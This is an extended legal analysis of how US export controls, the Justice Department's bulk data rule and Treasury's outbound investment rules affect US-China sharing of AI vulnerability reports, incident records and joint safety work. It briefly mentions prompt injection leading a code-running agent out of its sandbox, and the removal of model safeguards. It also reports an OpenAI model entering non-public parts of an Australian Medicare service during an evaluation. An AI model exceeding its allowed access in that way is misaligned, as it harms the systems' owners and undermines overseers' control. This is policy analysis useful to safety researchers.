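An agent that can run code is a harder case. A message hidden on a web page might cause the agent to leave its sandbox and carry out a stranger's commands. BIS names sandboxing as a protective countermeasure. It also defines a program as a sequence of instructions that a computer can execute, or that can be converted into executable form, so a lawyer might argue that the hidden message is software. An explanation of how to write such messages could then fall under 4E001.c. But this weakness looks much more like an ordinary vulnerability, so the testers could probably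 rely on the exclusion when they explain it to the agent's developer.

The exclusion does not override the rest of the control list, so the testers still need to check the biological entries if their report quotes dangerous answers about pathogens.

The cybersecurity entries don't distinguish between software flaws that people find and those that AI models find. Companies now use AI to search for flaws on a large scale. *3 lessons from frontier AI vulnerability research* (Kim, 2026) describes how Microsoft's FORGE Lab has extended this research from Windows to the kernel of Linux, the core of an operating system that Chinese companies also use.

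An American company can generally report a flaw in a Chinese vendor's product to that vendor privately. BIS says that a researcher needs no authorization to give a foreign vendor an exploit and the related information, even if the two agree never to publish it. A Chinese company that only uses the software can also qualify as a recipient, because its administrators are responsible for protecting its network.

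The Entity List is a bigger obstacle. Technology covered by the exclusion generally becomes EAR99, and sending EAR99 technology to a listed company usually still requires a license. An American laboratory that found a flaw in a Huawei router might therefore need a license to explain to Huawei how an attacker could exploit it. A warning that the flaw exists, without technical details, might contain no technology and so need no license, but Huawei would have to work out the details itself.

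**Exploit code that a model wrote.** The code alone is probably EAR99, but the model's record of how it wrote the code may be under tighter control. If the record explains which approaches failed and how the model got past a countermeasure, it could be technology for developing intrusion software. The company can send the record to the vendor that has to fix the flaw, but would probably need a license to send it to a Chinese AI developer that wanted to learn how well models can hack, because that developer isn't fixing the flaw.

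This is awkward for AI safety, because one of the main reasons to test a model is to learn what it can do. The American company could still report the score, the general type of attack and the conditions of the test. Sharing thousands of detailed records would be harder to justify, because they could also be used to train a better hacking model.

The program that ran the test may need its own classification. A general-purpose model that can write exploits is probably not "specially designed" to generate intrusion software, but a testing program that directs the model to write exploits and launch them fits 4D004 much better. ACE would not allow the company to send that program to a private Chinese developer just to improve the developer's security, since BIS rejects this purpose as too general. But BIS says that running such a program from a server in the United States is not an export, so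 the company could test the developer's systems remotely with the developer's permission.

### China's reporting rule

American companies may hesitate to report a flaw even when US law allows it, because Chinese law can require the recipient to tell its government. *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023) traces the requirement to regulations that three Chinese agencies published in July 2021 and that took effect in September. The regulations require vendors to share all vulnerability reports with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days, according to The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules*.

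Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, gives the same deadline but applies it to network operators. A Chinese company that only uses the affected software may therefore have to report the flaw too.

The objection is that Chinese intelligence could use the flaw before anyone fixes it. *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), by the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress, finds that China's Ministry of State Security exploits vulnerabilities submitted to the government. The Record's *Vulnerability laws create 'bug bounties with Chinese characteristics'* describes a similar finding by the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, that information about these vulnerabilities passes to state-sponsored hackers.

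This is a serious objection to sharing an unpatched flaw in software that hospitals and government agencies around the world use, but it is much weaker once most users have installed a patch. It is also weaker for a trick that works only on one Chinese chatbot, since Chinese intelligence would gain little to use against Americans. If the same trick works on American models, their developers have a good reason to fix those models before warning anyone in China.

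The reporting rule also complicates the use of ACE. A company can't use the exception if it has reason to know that someone will use the item to interfere with a computer system without its owner's permission, and awareness of a high probability is enough. A Chinese vendor's duty to report flaws doesn't by itself establish that an intelligence agency will misuse a particular tool, but a cautious lawyer might still advise sending a written explanation of the flaw instead of the tool. The exclusion for technology has no misuse condition, though the company must be sharing the information to get the flaw fixed.

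### Microsoft's early-warning program

For years, the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP) has given security companies early details of flaws in Microsoft products so that they can block attacks before customers install the patches. About a dozen Chinese companies belonged to it in 2025, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's cybersecurity crackdown is here*.

In July 2025, hackers attacked servers running SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software. Microsoft and others blamed at least some of the attacks on Beijing, and several security experts suspected a leak from MAPP, according to Reuters' *Microsoft scales back Chinese access to cyber early warning system*. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025) reports that Microsoft investigated a possible leak and then limited access for members in "countries where they're required to report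 vulnerabilities to their governments".

Under Microsoft's later terms, these members get general information six hours before the monthly patches come out, but no proof-of-concept code, which demonstrates that an attack works. Members without a reporting duty can get guidance 24 hours ahead if they are new and five days ahead if they are experienced. All members must sign a nondisclosure agreement, avoid selling attack tools and disclose any duty to report flaws to others.

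The case is often cited as a warning against sharing information about flaws with Chinese firms, although a leak from MAPP was suspected rather than proven. *Microsoft Severs Chinese Access to Cybersecurity Vulnerability Information* (2025), from the Washington think tank FDD, links the decision to China's routine exploitation of flaws in Microsoft products. Some Chinese members were well-established companies with customers abroad. Mei Danowski, who studies China's cybersecurity industry, told The Wire China in *Microsoft's Hacking Headache* (2025) that it was reasonable to include two of the oldest, VenusTech and NSFOCUS, if they weren't on a sanctions list. Other experts told the publication that some Chinese security companies also take part in offensive hacking.

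Microsoft didn't need to determine whether any member had leaked information, because a company can keep its promises to Microsoft and still have to tell its government about a flaw. The restriction therefore depends on the laws a member must follow, and it still gives Chinese companies some warning.

AI may have made even that limited warning riskier, because withholding proof-of-concept code offers less protection if a capable model can write the code from a general description. In November 2026, Microsoft's *Vulnerability shielding* said that attackers can turn a vulnerability into a working exploit within hours, while 38 percent of critical exposures from its monthly patches remain open for more than five days.

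An AI company that copied the program would also have to change the timing. Six hours may be enough for a security firm to write a rule that blocks an attack, but a developer may need weeks to retrain a model. The company could first send Chinese developers a filter for the known prompts, then explain the underlying weakness once the most exposed American models have a fix. The filter might still reveal part of the attack method, so the company would have to test how much an attacker could learn from it.

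## Incident records and the Justice Department's bulk data rule

Logs from a failed AI system often contain information about its users. The EAR apply mostly to the technical parts of an incident file, such as exploit details. A separate Justice Department rule, 28 CFR part 202, may bar a company from giving the users' data to anyone in China. The rule took effect on April 8, 2025, and implements an executive order from February 2024. According to the Department of Justice's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025), the rule responds to the concern that foreign governments could use Americans' data for purposes such as espionage and blackmail.

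### Who and what the rule covers

CU Anschutz's *Bulk Sensitive Data Access Rule*, a guide for researchers at an American medical campus, lists the rule's six "countries of concern" as China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran, North Korea, Venezuela and Cuba. The rule restricts dealings with these countries' governments and with "covered persons". Covered persons include any foreign company that is organized under Chinese law, has its main place of business in China, or is at least 50 percent owned by the Chinese state or other covered persons. They also include foreign individuals who live mainly in China or work for a covered company, and anyone the Attorney General designates. Practically every Chinese AI developer is therefore a covered person, whether or not it is on the Entity List.

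Anyone in the United States counts as a US person under the data rule, unless the Attorney General has designated them. A Chinese citizen on a work visa in San Francisco can therefore read user logs there, although the EAR would treat the same employee as a foreign person. The EAR go by citizenship and the data rule mostly goes by residence, so a Canadian who lives in Beijing would be treated as Canadian under the EAR but would generally fall under the data rule's restrictions. A company couldn't avoid those restrictions by flying a Beijing engineer to California to collect the data, because the rule also prohibits transactions meant to evade it.

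The rule protects six kinds of "sensitive personal data", mostly once they reach a "bulk" threshold.

| Kind of data | Bulk if it concerns more than | Where an incident file might contain it |
|---|---|---|
| Covered personal identifiers | 100,000 US persons | Email addresses linked to IP addresses |
| Personal health data | 10,000 US persons | Chats about symptoms or medication |
| Personal financial data | 10,000 US persons | Bank statements that users gave to an agent |
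| Biometric identifiers | 1,000 US persons | Voice prints that an assistant uses to recognize people |
| Precise geolocation data | 1,000 US devices | Phone coordinates accurate to within 1,000 meters |
| Human 'omic data, such as genetic data | 1,000 US persons, or 100 for genomic data | DNA test results that users uploaded |

The count includes all covered transactions between the same two parties over the preceding 12 months. If a file combines several kinds of data, the lowest threshold appears to apply to the whole file. A file with the identifiers of 90,000 users would be below the threshold, but adding their precise locations would lower the threshold to 1,000.

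The rule still covers a file after names are removed, because it applies "regardless of whether the data is anonymized, pseudonymized, de-identified, or encrypted". This is stricter than the EAR, under which sending properly encrypted files abroad may not count as an export.

The rule sets no minimum amount for "government-related data." This category includes precise location data for places on a Justice Department list, such as certain military sites, and any sensitive personal data that a party markets as linked to current or recent federal employees or contractors, or to former senior officials. A company that advertised chat logs as coming from Pentagon staff could break the rule by sharing the data of ten users.

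The rule covers bulk data only if a country of concern or covered person gets access to it through one of four arrangements. It prohibits "data brokerage", which broadly means selling data or licensing access to it, and restricts vendor, employment and investment agreements. The restricted agreements can go ahead if the American company meets security requirements written by CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. An American laboratory that met those requirements could therefore hire a Beijing contractor to work on a system that holds its incident logs. The rule prohibits all four arrangements for bulk human 'omic data.

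### Which incident records contain such data

A name linked to both an email address and an IP address is a covered personal identifier, and ordinary account records from an AI service often contain all three. A username by itself is not covered. Neither is a name linked only to an email address, because the rule excludes contact data linked only to other contact data.

Chat logs are harder to sort because users can type anything into them. Deleting every name, address and device number would remove the identifiers, but a conversation in which someone describes a cancer diagnosis would still be personal health data, even if nobody could tell who wrote it. The company would have to search the text of the conversations, because the rule applies to what a company "reasonably should have known" as well as to what it knew.

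Photos and recordings may count as biometric identifiers, which the rule defines as features used to recognize or verify a person. A face scan that the service used for logging in counts, but a holiday photo that a user uploaded probably doesn't.

A model can also contain personal data. The Department of Justice gives the example of a chatbot that was trained on bulk health data and can repeat that data when prompted. The company may not license the chatbot to a covered person if it knew or should have known that the chatbot could do this. An American laboratory that trained a misuse detector on real conversations would need to check whether the detector could reproduce them before licensing it to a Chinese developer.

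A technical summary avoids these problems if it describes only what failed, how often, under what conditions and what fixed it. The rule excludes data that doesn't relate to an individual, even if it's a trade secret. The rule also protects only data about US persons and their devices. It wouldn't cover a file on an incident that affected only Australian users, though other countries' privacy laws could apply.

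### Whether a free exchange is data brokerage

The rule defines data brokerage as selling data, licensing access to it, or "similar commercial transactions", where the recipient did not collect the data directly from the people concerned. A company that sends an incident file to warn a Chinese developer and asks for nothing in return has not sold anything. The phrase "similar commercial transactions" suggests that licensing must be commercial too.

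One of the rule's examples supports this reading. In it, an American researcher and a researcher in a country of concern exchange bulk genetic and related data for several months while writing a paper together. No money or "other valuable consideration" changes hands, and the Department of Justice concludes that this is not data brokerage. In the next example, a university in a country of concern gives an American researcher a grant that requires sharing the data. This is data brokerage because the researcher receives a financial benefit.

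Two companies that agree to swap incident files fall between these cases. The researchers in the first example also exchanged data, so an exchange isn't automatically a sale. But the companies would be improving commercial products, and each might hand over its files only because it expected the other's. A lawyer could reasonably call that valuable consideration. The examples can't settle the question because the rule states that they don't alter the meaning of its text.

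A one-way warning without payment is therefore probably not data brokerage, but a swap under contract is risky. Oddly, the rule may allow a company to give away data that it cannot sell. Privacy law and the company's promises to its users would still be obstacles, and the company would also need to check the Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act, a separate law that Congress passed in 2024.

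The rule may still apply if an American company sends the file to a safety organization in a third country. If the transfer is data brokerage, the company must get a contractual promise that the recipient won't pass the data on to China through data brokerage. It must also report any known or suspected breach of that promise within 14 days.

### Exemptions that might help

The data rule's protection for informational materials is a narrow form of the one Legion LegalTech invoked against the Anthropic order. The eCFR's *Information or informational materials* defines the term to include "expressive material" such as publications and films, and to exclude data that is "technical, functional, or otherwise non-expressive". An essay about an incident could qualify, but a table of user records almost certainly wouldn't. Separately, the definition of sensitive personal data excludes information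 that is already lawfully available to the public in widely distributed media.

The rule exempts the official business of the US government, including activities that an agency has authorized and transactions under a federal grant, contract or other agreement. The transfer itself has to fall within the agreement. In one example, an institution's federal grant pays only for laboratory equipment, so the grant doesn't exempt the institution's later contract with a foreign laboratory. An AI company couldn't use an unrelated government contract to justify sending user data to China.

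**Corporate groups.** An American company may share data with its own subsidiary or affiliate in China if the sharing is an ordinary part of administrative work, such as payroll, customer support or risk management. In a Department of Justice example, this exemption does not cover a company that sends bulk financial data to a Chinese research subsidiary to develop software. Sending chat logs to a Beijing team to retrain a model looks much more like that example, though a company might try to describe incident analysis as risk management.

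**International agreements.** The rule also exempts transfers that federal law or an international agreement requires or authorizes. It lists the 1979 US-China agreement on scientific and technological cooperation among these agreements, but a company would have to find a provision that authorizes its particular transfer. A future agreement on AI incidents could include such a provision.

An American bank may voluntarily give bulk personal data to Chinese financial institutions to identify fraud, if this is consistent with industry practice, because the rule treats it as part of providing financial services. AI companies have no similar exemption for sharing data to identify the cause of an incident, although one would be useful. They can ask the Justice Department for a license or an advisory opinion, but that takes time.

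### A file on 150,000 users

Suppose an American company's AI assistant starts showing people fragments of other users' conversations. The incident file has a row for each of the 150,000 affected US users, with an email address, an IP address, a device number and the leaked text. In 12,000 rows, the text mentions an illness or a treatment. A Chinese developer with a similar assistant asks for the file.

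The file exceeds two thresholds because it contains identifiers for more than 100,000 people and health data for more than 10,000. The rule prohibits selling the file to the Chinese developer. Sending it free as a warning may fall outside the rule, for the reasons above, but few lawyers would want to defend sending 150,000 users' private messages to China on that basis.

Most simple changes would not exempt the file from the rule. Replacing the email addresses with random codes doesn't help, because the rule covers pseudonymized data. The company also can't avoid the rule by sending 75,000 rows in March and the rest in September, because it must add up covered transactions over 12 months. Even if the company deleted all the identifiers, the file would still contain 12,000 health conversations, which are enough to make it bulk data.

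The company can instead share only the findings from the file. A two-page report might state that the fault affected 150,000 US users, appeared in three of every 1,000 sessions, and happened only when two sessions shared the same temporary memory. It would also describe a test that detects the fault and the change that fixed it. None of this is data about an individual, so the rule doesn't apply, even if the Chinese developer pays for the report. The EAR might still cover the test and the fix, but an unlisted developer could probably receive both without a license.

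The Chinese developer could not check the diagnosis against the original logs or train a detector on real leaks. Invented conversations that trigger the same fault could make up for much of this loss. The company should write them from scratch, since a real conversation with a few details changed may still count as de-identified data.

### The US-China incident channel

Governments could also pass on the findings. On September 20, 2026, after talks in New York with Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*). The two governments announced the incident channel and the AI dialogue at the end of President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that week. *U.S. And China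 Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. The White House said the next exchange would take place "by November 2026", and the Chinese text said "in November 2026".

On November 10, Bessent said a meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also quotes him as expecting the countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". The talks would then cover evaluation methods as well as incidents.

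The two presidents met in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi called for more communication and coordination on AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Bessent said the next day that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither account mentions the incident channel or a separate session of the dialogue. The governments may regard the Shenzhen meeting as the exchange they had promised for November, but no separate session is publicly known as of early December 2026. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

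An American agency could lawfully send a company's report through the channel. Giving the report to the agency doesn't give a covered person access to any data, and the agency's decision to forward it would be official government business, which the data rule exempts. That exemption doesn't extend to export law, so the agency and the company would still need to check any technical attachments under the EAR. A company that wrote directly to a Chinese ministry on its own initiative couldn't rely on the government exemption, but it wouldn't need to if the report contained no personal data.

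Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel, which incidents it would cover or what should happen after an alert. Christopher LaRoche argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the two countries still have no shared criteria for when to send an alert.

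An incident in June 2026 shows how difficult it could be to set a threshold for reporting intrusions. An OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI found no evidence that anyone had accessed individual patients' records. If the service had been Chinese, American officials would have had to decide whether an intrusion without known harm to patients was serious enough to report. If they waited for proof of harm, Beijing could discover the intrusion first, but reporting every minor intrusion could make officials stop paying attention.

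The public statements also don't cover how the governments would use companies' data. An American company can't tell whether an agency would forward its whole report or ask permission first, or whether Beijing could pass the report to the company's Chinese competitors. EconoTimes reports that Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, suggested starting with limited exchanges of technical information that reveals no sensitive details. A company could prepare for such exchanges by writing a full version of each incident report for the American agency and a second version, with only aggregate findings, that the agency could send to China.

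## Joint safety work and Treasury's outbound investment rules

American and Chinese organizations could also work on safety together, for example by writing papers or setting up a company that tests models. Most such work involves no investment, so the Treasury Department's outbound investment rules don't apply to it. The rules do apply to many joint ventures and ownership stakes, even when the parties exchange nothing that the EAR control.

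### Who and what the rules cover

The U.S. Treasury (2024) published the rules, 31 CFR part 850, in November 2024, and they took effect on January 2, 2025. They apply to "US persons", a term that covers much the same people and companies as in section 744.6 of the EAR, including anyone in the United States. A foreign subsidiary is not a US person, but an American company that holds more than half of its voting interest must report the subsidiary's notifiable deals and take all reasonable steps to prevent prohibited ones.

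An investment falls under the rules only if it is a "covered transaction" connected with restricted work on AI, chips or quantum technology. The main types are:

- buying shares in a Chinese company that does restricted work, or acquiring a right to shares later, for example through convertible debt;
- lending to such a company on terms that give the lender a share of the profits, a right to appoint directors, or similar powers that owners usually have;
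- entering a joint venture with a Chinese partner, in any country, that will do restricted work or plans to;
- acquiring, leasing or developing property or operations in China, if the American party knows or plans that this will result in a Chinese organization doing restricted work.

Treasury's outbound investment rules also cover some investments made through foreign funds. They do not cover licensing, consulting or procurement contracts unless the parties use them to evade the rules, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2025).

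A US person needs an exemption to carry out a prohibited transaction, and must report a notifiable one to Treasury within 30 days of completing it. Treasury does not review each deal, so investors have to work out for themselves which category applies. They are also responsible for facts that a "reasonable and diligent inquiry" would have revealed, such as how much computing power a Chinese company used to train its model.

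Treasury received only about 100 notifications in the program's first 21 months, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026). The first penalty involved a small investment that went unreported. Newsroom America's *Treasury Issues First Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program, Fining Amidi $200,000* (2026) reports that a Chinese fund controlled by Amidi, an American company, invested about $92,478 in Noematrix, a Chinese company that develops AI for robots. The investment would have been lawful if Amidi had reported it, but Amidi didn't and paid $200,000, more than twice the amount invested.

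### The AI tests

For AI, the category depends on what the Chinese company or the joint venture develops.

| AI system under development | Treatment under part 850 |
|---|---|
| Designed exclusively, or intended by the developer, for military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use | Prohibited |
| Trained with more than 10^25 computational operations | Prohibited |
| Trained with more than 10^24 operations, using primarily biological sequence data | Prohibited |
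| Any other system designed for military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use | Notifiable |
| Any other system intended for cybersecurity, digital forensics, penetration testing or the control of robots | Notifiable |
| Any other system trained with more than 10^23 operations | Notifiable |

A notifiable investment becomes a prohibited one if the Chinese company is on the Entity List or certain other government lists.

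The lower threshold applies to models trained mainly on biological data such as DNA and protein sequences. If a Chinese company trained such a model with 5 × 10^24 operations, Americans could not invest in the company. If it used the same amount of computation for an ordinary chatbot, they could invest but would have to notify Treasury.

The rules set no minimum amount of training for cybersecurity uses, so they can cover quite small safety tools. Training a small model to attack AI agents and find their weaknesses is penetration testing, so an American who bought shares in a Chinese start-up doing this would have to report the purchase. A program that watches for agents trying to escape a sandbox might count as a cybersecurity application. A small model that checks whether chatbots flatter their users probably wouldn't meet any of the tests.

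The start-up must also "develop" the system. Running someone else's unmodified model inside a testing program does not count as development, but making substantive changes to the model does. Treasury gives the example of removing a model's safeguards, which evaluators often do.

Treasury's rules exempt customizing or fine-tuning another company's model strictly for internal, non-commercial use. The law firm Pillsbury noted that Treasury had not defined exactly what this means. A Chinese laboratory that removed an open model's safeguards for its own biology tests could probably rely on the exemption. It could not if it were building a penetration-testing tool, because the exemption excludes penetration testing, digital forensics, robot control, and military, intelligence and surveillance uses.

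### The 2025 law and Treasury's proposal

Part 850 originally rested on a 2023 executive order. In December 2025, Congress gave the program its own basis in law by passing the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act as part of the fiscal year 2026 defense authorization act. The act directed Treasury to write new rules but, as the law firm HSF Kramer (2026) points out, did not immediately change the existing ones.

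Reed Smith's *Outbound investment rules expanded* reports that the COINS Act adds Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela to the outbound investment program, which had covered only China, including Hong Kong and Macau. Newsroom America's *Treasury Proposes Rule to Implement COINS Act Outbound Investment Curbs* (2026) reports that the act also adds supercomputing and hypersonic systems to the restricted sectors and lets Treasury add others.

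Under the act, Treasury must also let investors ask confidentially whether a planned investment would be prohibited, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. This could help a company that isn't sure whether its safety venture counts as developing AI.

Treasury published its proposed rules on October 22, 2026. They would prohibit investment in Chinese companies that develop any "super intelligence system", the administration's term for an AI system, according to WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026). The proposal would remove the thresholds in the table. Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* explains that AI is advancing too fast for a single benchmark to identify advanced models, and that the new definition would include anything that runs on a model, such as agent software.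 *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (Wiseman and Tang, 2026) reports that the proposal would apply only to investments of more than $50,000 and would exclude many stock purchases.

None of this is in force as of early December 2026. The public can comment until December 7, and the act requires a final rule by March 13, 2027. Investors have to follow part 850 until the new rules take effect. Anyone planning a venture that will close in spring 2027 should also check it against the proposal.

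### From a joint paper to an equity stake

An American laboratory that writes a paper with a Chinese developer isn't making an investment, so the rules don't apply, however large the developer's models are. A contract that sets out who will run which experiments doesn't change this. But part 850 doesn't define "joint venture", so if the two agree to run a business together selling a tool based on the research and split the profits, the agreement might count as a joint venture even if they never set up a company.

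A grant to a Chinese university laboratory is also outside the rules if the American donor gets no ownership rights. Suppose an American company gives a Shanghai laboratory $500,000 to study why models deceive their users. But if the grant agreement lets the company buy shares in any resulting start-up, that right could be a covered interest, depending on what the start-up does.

The provision on property and operations could also apply to the donor. In an example from the U.S. Treasury, an American buys land in China so that an unrelated chipmaker can make more chips of a restricted type. The purchase is a covered transaction even though the American owns no part of the chipmaker. The same reasoning would probably cover leasing a data center in Shanghai so that the university could train a model with more than 10^23 operations. The American company's plan would be enough, even if the university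 never trained the model, and Treasury could look for evidence of that plan in emails and board presentations.

Lawyers might disagree about whether the rules cover a cash grant that the university used to rent computing power. The company would not have acquired or leased anything, but Treasury could argue that the company had paid for the "development" of operations in China. The company could avoid the question by paying only for researchers' salaries.

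The provision on property and operations could also apply to an American company that opens its own safety laboratory in China. A company whose Chinese subsidiary already does AI work, as Microsoft's does, can rely on an exception for maintaining work the subsidiary was doing before January 2, 2025.

A jointly owned evaluation company is harder to classify. Suppose an American laboratory and a Chinese developer each own half of a company in Singapore that tests both partners' models. Part 850 applies to joint ventures "wherever located", so being in Singapore makes no difference. The company's classification depends on what it develops itself, not on the size of the Chinese partner's models.

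If the joint venture writes test questions, runs them on the partners' models and reports the scores, it stays outside the rules because it develops no AI. If it trains its own AI tool for penetration testing, the American partner must notify Treasury. If it removes the safeguards from an open model that someone else trained with more than 10^25 operations, the venture may be prohibited. It could argue that it uses the altered model only internally, but it is unclear whether selling the test results makes that use commercial. The American partner should settle these questions before signing, because the rules also cover what the venture plans to do later.

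Under the October proposal, the joint company might not be able to build even an automated grader, since a grader runs on a model. The proposal would also make contracts more important because, as Rhodium Group notes, it would cover companies whose management a Chinese person or organization can direct "by contract, or otherwise". It could therefore cover an American investor's purchase of shares in an evaluation company with no Chinese shareholders if a contract put a Chinese university in charge of the company's work.

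The two laboratories could avoid joint ownership by keeping separate testing teams, agreeing on common methods, and hiring each other's team as a contractor when they wanted an outside check. The export rules would still apply to any unpublished methods they exchanged. If they instead formed a jointly owned company in the United States and it held bulk data about Americans, the Chinese partner's share could be a restricted investment agreement under the Justice Department's data rule.

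The rules apply most clearly to an American firm that buys a stake in a Chinese developer, whatever safety conditions are attached. Suppose the firm wants to buy 5 percent of a private developer, on condition that outside experts test each new model and that the firm can veto the release of any model that fails. The rules prohibit the purchase if the developer has trained a model with more than 10^25 operations. If its largest model was trained with between 10^23 and 10^25 operations, the firm can buy the stake with those conditions as long as it notifies Treasury and the developer is neither on a restricted list nor planning a prohibited end use.

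The answer changes if the developer's shares are publicly traded, because Part 850 generally lets Americans buy such shares even if the company's models are far above the threshold. But a purchase loses this exception if it gives the investor rights beyond "standard minority shareholder protections". Part 850's examples of these protections include the right to block a sale of all the company's assets and the right to buy new shares to avoid dilution. A veto over model releases goes well beyond them, and a right to commission safety tests probably does too.

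A loan with safety conditions could raise a similar problem. The rules do not cover ordinary loans, and lenders often require borrowers to meet certain standards. But if the loan let the lender appoint a director to oversee safety, and the borrower did restricted work, it would be a covered transaction.

### Investor influence on safety

Critics of the rules could argue that they take away a way for American investors to influence safety at Chinese developers. An investor can ask for regular outside tests, access to incident records and a say in whether a model is safe enough to release, while an outsider can only make suggestions. The present rules prohibit new private stakes in the developers with the largest models, where such demands would matter most, and the proposal would extend the ban to those with small models. Critics could add that the exception for traded shares makes this worse,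 because an American fund can buy shares in a listed Chinese developer if it asks for nothing on safety, but may have to give up the purchase if it insists on a veto over dangerous releases.

In *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024), the U.S. Treasury argues that American investors often provide management help, contacts with talented people and easier access to further financing along with their capital. Craig Singleton of the think tank FDD told Wiseman and Tang that capital can speed up military-relevant capabilities "just as surely as technology transfer can". An investor who wanted better safety tests would probably send engineers to help set them up, and those engineers might well improve the model in other ways. Someone who buys a few shares on an exchange provides much less help.

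This is a good reason to restrict investors who take part in running a Chinese developer. It is a weaker reason to restrict an investor who only wants to see test results, because that information would flow from the Chinese company to the American one. Part 850 doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of influence.

An American investor may also have less influence over safety than it seems. A developer that can raise money in China has little reason to accept the investor's conditions, and the other shareholders could outvote a 5 percent holder on anything the investment agreement didn't guarantee. The Chinese government could overrule both the investor and the other shareholders. But a developer that wanted foreign customers might welcome an American investor's safety checks as a sign of quality.

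Americans can still seek some influence without investing. A company that licenses a testing tool to a Chinese developer can require it to run certain tests before each release, and can end the license if it doesn't. That threat is weaker if the developer has little need for the tool. An American safety researcher can also take a job at a Chinese developer, and part 850 lets employees accept shares or stock options as pay. The export rules would still limit which unpublished knowledge the researcher could bring and whom the work could benefit.

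An investor who believes that a particular stake would make Americans safer can ask Treasury for a national interest exemption. Part 850 lists factors including supply chains, defense production, American technological leadership and how blocking the deal would affect national security. AI safety is not listed, but Treasury may consider other factors and attach binding conditions. For example, it could let the investor commission safety tests but not help with training.

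## Whether enforcement risk deters lawful contact

Export law penalizes unlicensed sharing but not refusing to share, so it encourages over-compliance, the refusal of lawful contact or exchange because the legal risk seems too high or too costly to assess. At least one scientific publisher has over-complied, and some American researchers say they avoid lawful contact with Chinese colleagues. But no known study measures how often fear of export law stops an exchange about AI safety.

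### What a company risks

Civil liability under the EAR is generally strict, so BIS can penalize a company for an honest mistake. BIS has to prove knowledge only where a rule makes knowledge a condition, as the military-intelligence rule does.

The maximum civil penalty for each violation is $374,474 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The fixed amount appears in the August 2026 text of eCFR's *Adjustments for inflation to civil monetary penalties*. It normally rises every year, but Baker McKenzie reports that the White House budget office announced no increase for 2026. The Justice Department's bulk data rule rests on a different law, for which the fixed amount is $377,700.

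Twice the transaction value of a free warning is zero, so the maximum penalty would usually be the fixed amount. BIS could still try to assign a monetary value to an unpublished training recipe. It can also treat each transmission as a separate violation, so a dozen unlicensed emails could cost nearly $4.5 million.

Willful violations are crimes. *Export Controls Without Borders* (2026) gives the maximum penalty as 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. An engineer who honestly believed that a grading rubric needed no license should not face prison, but one who ignored a lawyer's warning might. Companies can pay far more than $1 million, because courts can also order forfeiture and base fines on what a company gained from the violation.

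The Export Control Reform Act also lets BIS revoke a company's licenses and ban it from exporting. For an AI company with customers abroad, a ban could cost more than any fine, since it could cover software that those customers download.

Congress can investigate even when nobody has shown that a company broke the law. In September 2024, Georgia Tech said it would end its partnership with Tianjin University, which is on the Entity List, after questions from a House committee. *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026), from the think tank FDD, called for a congressional investigation into sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries. Commerce had left it unclear for about a year whether those sales needed a license, then issued guidance in May 2026 saying they did. A company that relies on a lenient reading of an unclear rule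 may therefore have to defend that reading in public later.

### Recent penalties

In July 2025, Cadence Design Systems, a California maker of chip design tools, agreed to plead guilty to conspiring to violate export controls. The customer was China's National University of Defense Technology, which BIS had put on the Entity List in 2015 over supercomputers it believed supported nuclear explosive simulation. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million*, Cadence exported tools to the university at least 59 times under the alias Central South CAD Center. Cadence's head of sales in China told colleagues to write the university's name only in Chinese characters because the subject was "too sensitive".

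Cadence agreed to criminal penalties of nearly $118 million and civil penalties of more than $95 million, for a total of just over $140 million after the two agencies credited part of each payment against the other. The exports included design technology that university staff downloaded from Cadence's website, so a company can violate export controls without shipping anything.

The largest known Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) settlement of 2026 is with Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking equipment. According to BIS's *Applied Materials to Pay $252 Million Penalty to BIS* (2026), the company sent about $126 million worth of equipment to South Korea for assembly and then on to a listed Chinese customer. The penalty was twice the value of the goods, the legal maximum. The settlement also includes a three-year export ban, which BIS has suspended as long as the company pays and completes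 its audits, according to Mondaq's *Export Enforcement Update*.

Applied Materials made a legal error that should worry compliance staff at other companies. According to Miller Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), the company's staff used a test from import law that does not appear in the EAR to decide whether the equipment still counted as American. But the company had also moved assembly to Korea to avoid losing a customer's business, so this was more than a clerical mistake.

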